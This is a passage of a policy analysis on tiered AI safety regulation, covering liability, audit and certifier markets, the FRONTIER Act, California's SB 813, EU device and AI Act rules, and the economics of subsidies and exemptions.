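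Other results support this. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, as one would expect if small companies could escape large judgments through bankruptcy. The share of lawsuits against small manufacturers that ended in bankruptcy also rose sharply after the move. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after the defence had already disappeared, safety didn't improve. If extra competition or a change in reporting had caused the earlier gains, similar gains would probably have appeared in 2015 too.

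The evidence on the riskier devices is much weaker. Rogers had only 12 device types to study, and the preferred estimate points to a rise in hospitalisations but isn't statistically significant. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a discussion of an earlier version of the study, Fiedler described the injury results for this group as "Mixed signs, somewhat noisy". The FDA also chose devices it already thought were safe enough for a lighter class, so the results don't show what would happen if it moved devices at random.

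The effect of lighter review also depends on how long a type of device has been on the market. Rogers estimates that moving from Class III to Class II tends to improve safety only after about 30 years, and moving from Class II to Class I only after about 63 years. These cutoffs are rough, but they make sense because testing before sale is most useful when nobody yet knows how a product fails. By that standard, frontier AI models are at the age when lighter review is most likely to raise risk.

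The entry results don't directly apply to AI developers either, because leaving Class III saved a company tens of millions of dollars, far more than a yearly AI audit is likely to cost.

### Do AI developers face comparable liability?

Lawsuits can cost American medical device makers up to 3.8% of their yearly revenue. A patient with a faulty hip implant knows which product failed and who made it. Some AI cases look similar, such as the lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. The user has a record of the conversation and knows which company runs the chatbot.

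Other harms are much harder to trace. If a business adapts a general-purpose model and the resulting chatbot gives dangerous advice, the model's developer can blame the way the business set it up. Tsoy therefore assumes in his main model that the business pays for all accidents and the developer pays for none. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If someone misuses an open-weight model, the developer may be in another country and have earned nothing from it.

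Both small and large developers can cause more harm than they can pay for. A five-person company with a popular app can't pay for serious injuries to many users, and even a very large developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. So liability is probably a reasonable substitute for safety rules when the harm is common, traceable and small compared with the developer's assets, but it is a poor one in the catastrophic cases that frontier safety laws address.

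The device study also suggests looking at whether a change of tier alters an AI developer's legal protection. Manufacturers in the 1990s became more careful after losing a legal defence. A developer that moves to a lower tier without losing any legal protection is like the device makers of 2015, and there is no reason to expect it to become more careful. The move would matter more if a certificate comes with protection from lawsuits.

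### Evidence on AI developers themselves

There is little direct evidence on how tiers change the risks developers take. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House. It found that partial compliance was widespread and that some companies used marketing material to report their progress. That fits the idea that companies do the visible part of a promise first. But the commitments had no tiers, and because they were voluntary, the study can't show whether a legal duty would have worked better.

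Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Choi and colleagues quote the letter as a sign that competition affects even a developer known for its commitment to safety. The letter is one person's view, and it doesn't separate competitive pressure from other pressures, such as the need to raise money.

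The safety frameworks that appeared before legal deadlines are better evidence, but they show only that duties change what companies write down. It is harder to observe whether the companies also test more thoroughly or delay more releases.

No study isolates the effect of an AI developer's tier on how carefully it acts. The first American law with such tiers has been in force for less than a year, and only a handful of companies are in its upper tier. Those companies also differ from the rest in size, model capability and public scrutiny, so simply comparing accident rates would not separate the law's effect from the effects of these differences. Researchers studying AI developers do not yet have anything like the data Rogers used, which covered dozens of device types, decades of injury reports and comparable products that stayed in their old class.

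## Who certifies developers and how their number affects cost

A developer's audit costs depend partly on how many qualified assessors are available. F is therefore partly a market price, and a law can raise it by requiring more audits than existing assessors can carry out.

### When there are too few assessors

Suppose an audit takes $1 million of work, six firms can each do two a year, and a new law requires 20 developers to have one. Only 12 developers can be audited that year. If the audit firms raise their fee, it will rise until eight developers give up, perhaps at $3 million. The fixed cost F has then tripled for the same work, and at a 10% margin each remaining developer needs another $20 million in revenue to break even. If the firms keep the fee at $1 million, eight developers have to wait.

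Waiting is worst for a firm that has little cash and can't sell without the certificate. A start-up with $5 million in the bank that spends $400,000 a month has $1.4 million left after a nine-month wait, enough for three and a half more months to find customers. If the wait is 15 months, it runs out of money before it gets the certificate. A large company may lose more money over the same 15 months, but it can cover its costs by selling older products or borrowing.

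The American AI laws don't require approval before release, so a shortage of auditors there would mostly raise fees. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer without its yearly audit could owe up to $1 million for each day of violation. A company facing that penalty would pay almost any fee, so only competition among auditors would keep the price near cost. The audit duty would start a year after enactment, whether or not there were enough auditors. Auditors would also need experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, who are scarce.

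The duty to hire an IVO has a more lenient start date, one year after the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client. But a single IVO with room for one client would begin that one-year period for every developer in the top tier.

The top tier is also a small market, with about five companies according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If each paid $5 million a year, IVOs would share $25 million. If each IVO needed $8 million a year to keep its experts and secure offices, the market could support only three. Assessors therefore also need enough business to cover their fixed costs, and exempting small developers removes customers who could have supported more assessors. The bill eases this by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so a small group of specialists could take part without its own licence.

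### Europe's medical device certificates

The European Union has already required thousands of companies to buy certificates from too few certifiers, under its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

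The regulation covered devices already on sale, so it created a wave of applications. It also required every notified body to qualify again under stricter standards. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), very few bodies had qualified when the rules took effect, which caused bottlenecks. The figures below come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys the bodies for the Commission. The count of bodies includes one that handles only laboratory tests, which have their own regulation.

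| Date | Approved bodies | Device applications so far | Device certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| October 2023 | 41 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 51 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The last figure for applications is lower than the one before because a few bodies changed how they count them. The gap between applications and certificates only roughly measures the queue, since applications include refusals, withdrawals and changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. Still, the gap grew from about 7,900 in March 2023 to about 18,100 in June 2025, even though the number of bodies had risen by almost a third.

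IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that, when a manufacturer needed both its quality system and a product certified, 60% of bodies took 13 to 18 months and another 29% took 19 to 24. The start-up with $5 million would probably have run out of money. But manufacturers had the file for 58% of that time on average, so in an 18-month process the certifier had it for about seven and a half months. The most common reason for refusing an application was incompleteness. However, the survey starts counting when the two sides sign a contract, so it leaves out the time spent finding a body willing to take the client.

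Many companies responded by selling fewer products. A study by the consultancy EY, described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges. That figure doesn't show how many devices disappeared from the market, or how many did so because of the queue. The regulation also required more clinical evidence, which would have led companies to drop some products even if there had been plenty of certifiers. The Commission's own evaluation found that the rules had made devices safer but at "high and often disproportionate" cost. About 90% of the industry's companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees.

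Older devices originally had until May 2024 to get new certificates. In 2023, fearing that hospitals would lose critical devices, the EU extended this deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk. It also postponed the deadlines for laboratory tests twice, and the last of them is now the end of 2029. The Commission admits that the extensions gave companies more time but did not fix the underlying problems. They also reduced the advantage of companies that had paid for certificates early, which gives others a reason to wait next time.

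The EU has now set maximum times for each stage of the notified bodies' work. The consultancy I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 for the quality audit, 90 for the technical documents and 20 for the decision. That is 260 days if the stages run one after another. These limits don't give certifiers more staff, though, and a busy certifier may meet them by turning clients away.

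The EU made the mistake of starting the duty before any certifier was ready. The FRONTIER Act avoids that mistake in its rule for IVOs but repeats it in its rule for yearly audits.

### What a single certifier would reveal

A shortage of certifiers can also make certificates less informative. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed why in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In his model, sellers know the quality of their products but buyers don't. A certifier that can test quality perfectly announces a fee and decides in advance how much of the result to publish.

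Suppose 100 developers sell products whose values to buyers are spread evenly between zero and $10 million. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $2.5 million. The 50 developers with the most valuable products pay the fee, and the certifier earns $125 million.

If the certifier publishes only that a product has a certificate, it can charge $5 million. Buyers pay $5 million for any certified product, because that is the average value, and assume that an uncertified product is worthless. Even the best developer therefore has to buy the certificate. All 100 developers pay, so the certifier earns $500 million, the developers keep nothing, and buyers don't learn which products are better.

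If some products are bad enough to harm their buyers, the certifier rejects those and passes everything else. This gives buyers some protection, but the standard is very low. The result is more worrying for AI because the model counts only what a product is worth to its buyer, so harm to other people doesn't affect the pass mark. The model also treats quality as fixed in advance, so it leaves out how little reason a low pass mark gives a developer to improve.

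Lizzeri also found conditions under which competing certifiers reveal everything. For AI, this suggests that a single licensed IVO would charge a high fee and, if it could choose, disclose little. The FRONTIER Act addresses the disclosure problem by defining the standard in law and requiring a detailed written assessment, but it does not limit fees.

### Why certifiers hide failures

Competition among certifiers also creates a problem when sellers choose who certifies them. In *Fear of Rejection? Tiered Certification and Transparency* (2013), the economists Emmanuel Farhi, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole assume that sellers want both a chance at a high rating and protection from the stigma of rejection. Certifiers compete for sellers, so they have a reason to offer both. Under some conditions, a seller first goes to a demanding certifier that keeps its rejections secret, then to an easier one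 if rejected.

Here is an example with invented numbers. There are 60 developers: 20 strong ones whose products are worth $9 million, 20 middling ones worth $6 million and 20 weak ones worth nothing. No developer knows which kind it is. A demanding assessor passes only the strong, and an easier one passes the strong and the middling. Half of each kind can afford only one assessment and go straight to the easier assessor. The other half try the demanding assessor first.

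The easier assessor certifies ten strong developers, ten middling ones that came to it directly and ten middling ones that had already failed elsewhere. If nobody can see the failures, buyers pay the average, $7 million, for any of the 30. If failures were public, the ten that had failed would get $6 million each and the other 20 would get $7.5 million each.

So secrecy is worth $1 million to a middling developer that could afford two attempts, and it means a $0.5 million loss for each developer that could afford only one. If assessments are expensive, the developers that can afford only one attempt will mostly be small.

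The same fear of rejection helps explain why a certifier offers tiers. If there is a top grade and a basic grade, a developer that misses the top one gets the basic certificate without paying for a second application or being labeled a failure. This is convenient for developers, but a buyer who doesn't know the scale may mistake the basic grade for a good one.

### The plans for AI assessors

Several governments and scholars have proposed private assessors for AI. The proposals differ on whether a developer must hire one and what it gains by doing so.

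| Plan | Status | Who approves assessors | Must a developer hire one? | What a good assessment brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | Bill | The Commerce Department | Yes, in the top tier | Compliance with the law |
| California's SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | No | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Regulatory markets | Academic proposal | Government | Yes | Compliance with the law |
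| Private governance | Academic proposal | A government commission | No | Protection from some lawsuits |

The idea of regulatory markets comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their 2023 paper proposes that governments license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to choose and pay one of them but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and quality.

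Dean Ball (2025) proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that passes a private body's yearly audit couldn't be sued for harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection wouldn't cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball suggests that a legislature could also limit it to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. This protection is worth more to a company with more users, so large developers would probably join first.

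Ball also argues that developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. If the government revoked that certifier's licence for carelessness, every company it had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. But a developer can't inspect its certifier's other clients, and revoking the licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

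California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's idea, but the enacted version is much weaker. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no shield from lawsuits. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs, and it states that no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, the fact that a developer had an audit that followed an identified standard would be relevant but not conclusive. The clause does not mention whether the developer passed.

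The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law from January 2029. They must pay a yearly fee and can't have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The fee could reduce the supply of assessors at first because it is a fixed cost for small auditors. Licensed accounting firms may be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, which should help them enter the market, although few accountants know how to test an AI model.

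Business groups objected that an earlier version of AB 1405 would impose audits before there were standards or qualified auditors, according to the California Legislature. That objection is much weaker against the enacted laws, which regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI said it would prefer independent assessments to be required nationally.

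Connecticut's 2026 AI law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The cap of five makes the assessors easier to supervise but also limits competition among them.

### Should developers hire their own referees?

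Under most of these plans, the developer picks the assessor and pays it. The AI Frontiers essay calls this a key design flaw, because an assessor that is too strict may lose the client.

The best evidence I know of on this problem comes from pollution audits.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much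 of the improvement came from the payment method. Emissions are also much easier to recheck than the adequacy of an AI safety plan.

One reply from supporters of IVOs is that the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits and SB 813's criteria for IVOs both forbid payment that depends on the result. That prevents a developer from buying a good report outright, but not from hiring someone friendlier the next year.

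Fathom, a nonprofit that backed SB 813 and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, relies on the threat of losing the licence to keep verifiers rigorous. It praises the FRONTIER Act for holding competing verifiers to one public standard and letting the government remove those whose work is inadequate. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a strong incentive, but a regulator with only three IVOs may hesitate to close one and leave its clients without a verifier.

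The threat matters more because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without that protection, few firms might be willing to assess a frontier model, and those that did would need to charge for the risk. But the protection also means that an IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence and reputation but would not have to pay damages for a catastrophe.

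Hidden failures are less of a problem under the FRONTIER Act than in Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's model, because the IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a strict IVO, but the government would still have the unfavourable report. SB 813 requires IVOs to report their methods each year but not their clients' results, so a developer in California could keep an unfavourable assessment private.

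An assessor can depend on a developer for more than its fee. METR, for example, used free credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's own agents, according to a news page on State Senator Jerry McNerney's website. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an IVO is free of "operational" dependence on the company it assesses, and relying on that company's free computing might count against the IVO. An IVO that has to buy its own computing is more independent but charges a higher fee.

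AI Frontiers would replace the certifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose its own money. That is a better incentive than a licence, but it works only up to the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. The scheme would also require enough insurers able to judge a frontier model, and they would need the same scarce experts as the IVOs.

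### The case for government examiners

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and argues that outside audits alone aren't enough, according to amuse on X. A government agency wouldn't risk losing clients, and if it examined every leading developer, it could also compare them, which an IVO with one or two clients can't do.

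A government agency can also be slow, and developers would have no competing certifier to turn to. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI and would be vulnerable to political pressure. The newsletter argues that private assessors would be easier to defend in a congressional hearing, but harder to defend in practice if only a few firms could do the certification. It recommends that assessors publish their waiting times and give reasons for rejections, and that Congress decide whether developers can take their evidence to a new assessor. Those conditions would be just as useful for a government agency.

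Government examiners don't always act on what they find, either, as the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

Neither arrangement settles what assessors should check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. This shortage of good tests makes good assessors scarce, whoever employs them.

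The FRONTIER Act combines private assessors with some government checking. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked readings. If there were only one IVO, however, the Under Secretary could only ask it to check its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so there might be only one IVO by then, or none.

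## Remedies and what each one does

A developer that can choose its tier picks the upper one if its scale is at least F/(m1 − m0), the fixed compliance cost divided by the extra margin the upper tier brings. A government that wants more developers in the upper tier can lower F, raise the upper tier's margin (m1) or lower the lower tier's margin (m0). In the certification example, F is $2 million a year and the margins are 12% and 10%, so the cutoff is $100 million.

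| Remedy | Calculation | Sorting cutoff | Break-even scale, lower tier | Break-even scale, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million ÷ 0.02 | $100 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| A subsidy pays 75% of F | $0.5 million ÷ 0.02 | $25 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| The upper tier's advantage rises from 2 points to 5 | $2 million ÷ 0.05 | $40 million | $10 million | $20 million |
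| Baseline duties cost the lower tier one point of margin | $2 million ÷ 0.03 | $67 million | $11 million | $25 million |

The subsidy lowers the cutoff most and makes entry no harder, but taxpayers have to fund it. Of the three developers in the earlier example, with revenue of $20 million, $60 million and $400 million, only the largest certifies without a remedy. With the subsidy, the $60 million developer certifies too. The subsidy costs $3 million a year, and half of that goes to the largest developer, which would have certified anyway.

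The larger advantage brings in the same developer but costs much more. Three extra points of margin on $460 million of certified sales come to $13.8 million a year, which customers, taxpayers or accident victims pay, depending on the form the advantage takes. The baseline duties bring in no developers because $60 million is still below the cutoff, so in this example they reduce harm only if they make the lower tier safer.

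The last row assumes that the duties cost certified developers nothing extra, perhaps because the certificate already covers them. If the duties cost both tiers one percentage point of sales, the margins become 9% and 11%, and the cutoff stays at $100 million. If they instead cost each uncertified developer a flat $1 million a year, the cutoff falls to $50 million, but the lower tier's break-even scale doubles to $20 million.

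### Paying for compliance or sharing its cost

The $60 million developer would gain $1.2 million a year from a certificate that costs $2 million, so it needs a $0.8 million subsidy to break even. A 75% subsidy pays it $1.5 million, almost twice that amount.

Whether even a $0.8 million subsidy is worth paying depends on how much harm it prevents. In the earlier example, certifying this developer prevents $0.3 million of harm a year if harm scales with revenue, so the subsidy costs more than the harm it prevents. If every developer is equally harmful, certification prevents $0.8 million of harm a year, which equals the subsidy.

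A government could save money by limiting the subsidy to developers with less than $100 million in revenue. But a certified developer that grew past that limit would lose $1.5 million and need another $12.5 million in revenue to make up for it. A subsidy also does little when assessors are scarce, because developers bid up the price of the few available audits and the subsidy goes to the assessors.

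Fees scaled to size need no public money. The three developers' certificates cost $6 million in total, or 1.25% of their combined revenue. If each pays that share of its own revenue, the smallest pays $0.25 million, the middle one $0.75 million and the largest $5 million. All three then earn more with a certificate than without one. The largest, for example, makes a profit of $42 million instead of $39 million.

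Using the largest developer's fees to subsidize small developers' certification fails if the largest developer can switch to a certifier that charges only what the work costs. A government could prevent this by collecting the fee as a levy and paying the assessors itself, which would also stop developers from rewarding lenient assessors.

Shared evaluation tools save developers from each paying for the same work. Suppose ten developers each spend $500,000 a year on a test of whether their models help people build biological weapons. If a public body instead spends $1 million a year on one good test that costs each developer $100,000 to run, total spending falls from $5 million to $2 million. Each developer's F falls from $2 million to $1.6 million, and the cutoff falls from $100 million to $80 million. However, a shared test gives every developer the same blind spots, and a developer that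 gets hold of it can train its model to pass.

Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's audits or certificates. If $1.2 million of F consists of doing the same $400,000 job for three governments, recognition saves $800,000 and lowers the cutoff to $60 million. This costs taxpayers almost nothing and makes it easier for new developers to enter the market, but developers will go to the most lenient government whose certificate the others accept. Recognition is safe only among governments that have similar standards and check each other's work.

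A sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before it has to meet every rule. It helps most when a company doesn't know what the regulator wants. A supervised trial with an agreed list of tests might have spared the self-driving start-up PerceptIn much of the 400 working days it spent on one European city's questions. The regulator pays for the supervision, so places are limited. A sandbox can also raise risk if the company tests on members of the public who haven't agreed to take part.

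### What Europe has done for small firms

Under the EU's high-risk rules, relief lowers the scale at which a firm can afford to stay in the market. The rules are compulsory, so there is no sorting cutoff to lower.

The AI Act included some relief from the start for small and medium-sized firms, which EU law defines as those with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they may submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission must provide. A user's post on Futurium, a discussion site run by the Commission, also mentions lower fees for conformity assessment. The lower fees help only firms that need an outside assessor, and many suppliers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

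In July 2026 the EU extended the relief to "small mid-caps" through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These companies have outgrown the small-firm definition but have fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they get the simplified documentation, which outside assessors must accept, more proportionate expectations for quality management, priority access to sandboxes and lower caps on fines.

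According to the law's preamble, growing firms suddenly face the rules for large enterprises while they still struggle with paperwork much as small firms do. Raising the threshold reduces this problem. If the relief is worth €100,000 a year to a company with a 10% margin, the company needs €1 million of turnover beyond the threshold to make up for losing it. That is 2% of turnover at the old threshold and 0.7% at the new one.

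The savings are probably modest. If simpler requirements cut the cost of a quality management system by a third, the company in the earlier example with €1 million in other fixed costs would break even at €10.9 million to €11.2 million in turnover, instead of €11.4 million to €11.8 million.

The lower caps on fines also help small firms, but they are a more worrying remedy. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the AI Act caps a small firm's fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. For a firm with €10 million in turnover, the cap is €300,000, which is about what it costs to set up a quality system. A firm that expected only a fine might decide not to comply. The main deterrent is therefore the regulator's power to take the product off the market.

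The biggest change delays duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The first delay, of sixteen months, gives a company a one-time saving of about €95,000 on the upkeep of a quality system. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

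That is mostly right about the cost of compliance. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by ACT, the trade group for small app developers, welcomes the extension but makes the same complaint, since a later deadline doesn't change the cost of certifying a product. It also warns that there are still too few assessment bodies to handle the coming increase in work, and that developers of general-purpose models got no relief.

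Some changes should lower costs permanently. The Commission must request technical standards that cover the AI Act and older product laws together, so a company can follow one set. It can also switch off AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. Both changes are a form of mutual recognition between laws instead of countries, and they help firms of every size.

The delay may also hurt new entrants. According to Orrick, a high-risk system on the market before December 2027 has to meet the duties only if its supplier substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the cost for years, while a rival that launches in January 2028 pays it from the start. This gives companies a reason to rush products out and then avoid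 substantial changes, which is bad for safety if a skipped update would have fixed a problem.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many firms use the relief, probably because the duties it lightens haven't started. National governments have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), and the terms of a possible EU-wide sandbox are unsettled. The definition of a small mid-cap may also come to differ between EU laws. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports a separate provisional deal that would set the limits at 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover for other product laws. A company with €180 million in turnover could then count as a small mid-cap under those laws but not under the AI Act.

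### Rules that wait until AI can do the paperwork

The Commission first proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to when standards and other support tools become available, according to IPEX, a site where EU parliaments share documents. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version of the Commission's idea, "automatability triggers", which are clauses that put a rule into effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The two legal scholars place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI, but they agree that AI will make compliance cheaper.

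One example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that, compared with using the internet, make a beginner 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. Checking whether a model meets these criteria currently takes human experts, whom large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

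Under the trigger, the law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists that meets four conditions. It must

- correctly tell whether the law covers a model;
- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model;
- produce a summary that a person can easily check.

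The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change. Compute and revenue thresholds are meant to ensure that only rich companies pay the cost of compliance, without changing that cost, whereas a trigger caps it for everyone.

Automating compliance would reduce F but not eliminate it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the testing, security monitoring, staff training and report writing, but it can't guard a data centre in person, replace the human testers that some rules may require, or shorten a mandatory waiting period. If $1.5 million of the $2 million can be automated and AI cuts that part by 90%, F falls to $650,000 and the cutoff to $32.5 million.

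Dangerous models could arrive before the tool that detects them, and O'Keefe and Frazier accept that triggers could make rules come too late. I think triggers have two further problems.

One problem is that nobody could easily confirm the 1% miss rate. To be 95% sure that a test misses no more than one dangerous model in 100, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss. There aren't that many, so the evaluator would have to use variants of a few, and a test can do well on those but badly on a new model.

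The other concerns incentives. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that a trigger gives companies reason to expect a market for compliance tools. But the companies best able to build the tool are the leading AI developers, and the rule applies to them once the tool exists. A public body or an independent start-up would have a better reason to finish it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest public support, such as subsidised computing and promises to buy a working tool, and they warn that a single seller could charge too much.

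The $10,000 cap also looks low for anything beyond a screening test. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of AI computing, forty times the cap. Automation can shift the cost of a thorough investigation from salaries to computing, but it doesn't eliminate that cost.

### When a subsidy lowers safety

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI: Compute Pricing and the Safety Tax*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers racing to build a powerful AI. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Performance is p = B·Xp^β, where Xp is the computing power spent on it. Safety is s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ), where Xs is the computing power spent on safety and s is the odds against that developer causing a disaster.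 θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

A subsidy that makes computing cheaper lets a developer buy more of it for both safety and performance. If the developer doubles both, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are 0.5 and θ is 2, safety falls by 29%. A developer whose odds against a disaster were 9 to 1 then has odds of 6.4 to 1, so its chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 14%. If θ is 0.5 instead, safety rises by 19% and the chance of disaster falls to about 8.5%. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller.

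Subsidising just one developer can improve safety if the subsidy is enormous, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner has room to be careful. This depends on the prize being fixed, so that the winner gains nothing from improving its performance further. A moderate subsidy can reduce safety. When safety and performance conflict strongly, helping the weaker developer catch up makes both less careful, and helping the stronger one is usually less harmful. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often lowers safety too, because the rivals respond by taking more risks.

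This subsidy pays for computing, while a compliance subsidy pays for audits. The two have the same effect when the developer would have bought the audit anyway. The $400 million developer in the certification example would have, so it can spend its $1.5 million subsidy on making its model more powerful. The $60 million developer, by contrast, would not get certified without the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues therefore give a good reason to restrict compliance subsidies to developers that wouldn't otherwise comply.

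The amounts are also far too small to change a race at the frontier, where $1.5 million is 0.15% of a $1 billion budget. Firms can't enter or leave the market in the model, so it can't show what happens when a subsidy keeps an extra competitor in business. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many sets of invented numbers, so their results are patterns in a model, not general proofs.

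### Rewarding certified developers

A government can make the upper tier more attractive by buying AI only from certified developers. This is a large reward for a developer if the government accounts for a fifth of its possible sales, but it is worth almost nothing to one that sells to consumers or gives its model away. Taxpayers pay through higher prices, because fewer companies can bid.

A small contract of fixed value helps small developers more than a benefit proportional to revenue does. If certification brings every developer a contract that earns $1 million a year, the revenue cutoff for certifying becomes ($2 million − $1 million)/0.02, or $50 million, so a developer with $60 million in revenue certifies. The government could reserve such contracts for small companies. However, uncertified rivals that lose government customers and are near the break-even scale may close.

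The value of legal protection to a developer is proportional to the damages it expects to pay. If lawsuits cost three cents of every dollar of sales, a complete shield for certified developers raises the advantage from two points to five and lowers the cutoff to $40 million. The shield costs the government nothing, which helps explain its appeal to legislators. The people who would have won those lawsuits bear the losses instead, and certified developers may take less care over anything the certifier doesn't check. California's SB 813 now offers only a right to show the court that an audit took place, which is probably worth much less than three points of margin.

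Both rewards fail if the certificate is easy to get, because a developer can then collect the contract or the shield without becoming safer. A larger reward makes such a certificate more attractive. A government should therefore have some evidence that certified developers are safer before it increases either reward.

### When exempting small developers makes sense

The usual defence of exemptions is that compliance costs are partly fixed, while the benefits of regulating a firm grow with its size. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* models this mathematically and finds that the model favours small-business exemptions, though practical issues such as transaction costs complicate the conclusion.

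Suppose the two cents of margin that a certificate adds per dollar of sales reflect real value to customers, and that the certificate also prevents half a cent of harm to others. The certificate is then worth 2.5 cents per dollar of sales to society, which covers its $2 million cost for developers with at least $80 million in sales. For the developer with $20 million in sales, it would cost $2 million and produce $0.5 million of benefit, so exempting that developer is right. Developers with sales between $80 million and $100 million should certify but won't, because they don't count the harm that certifying would prevent to others.

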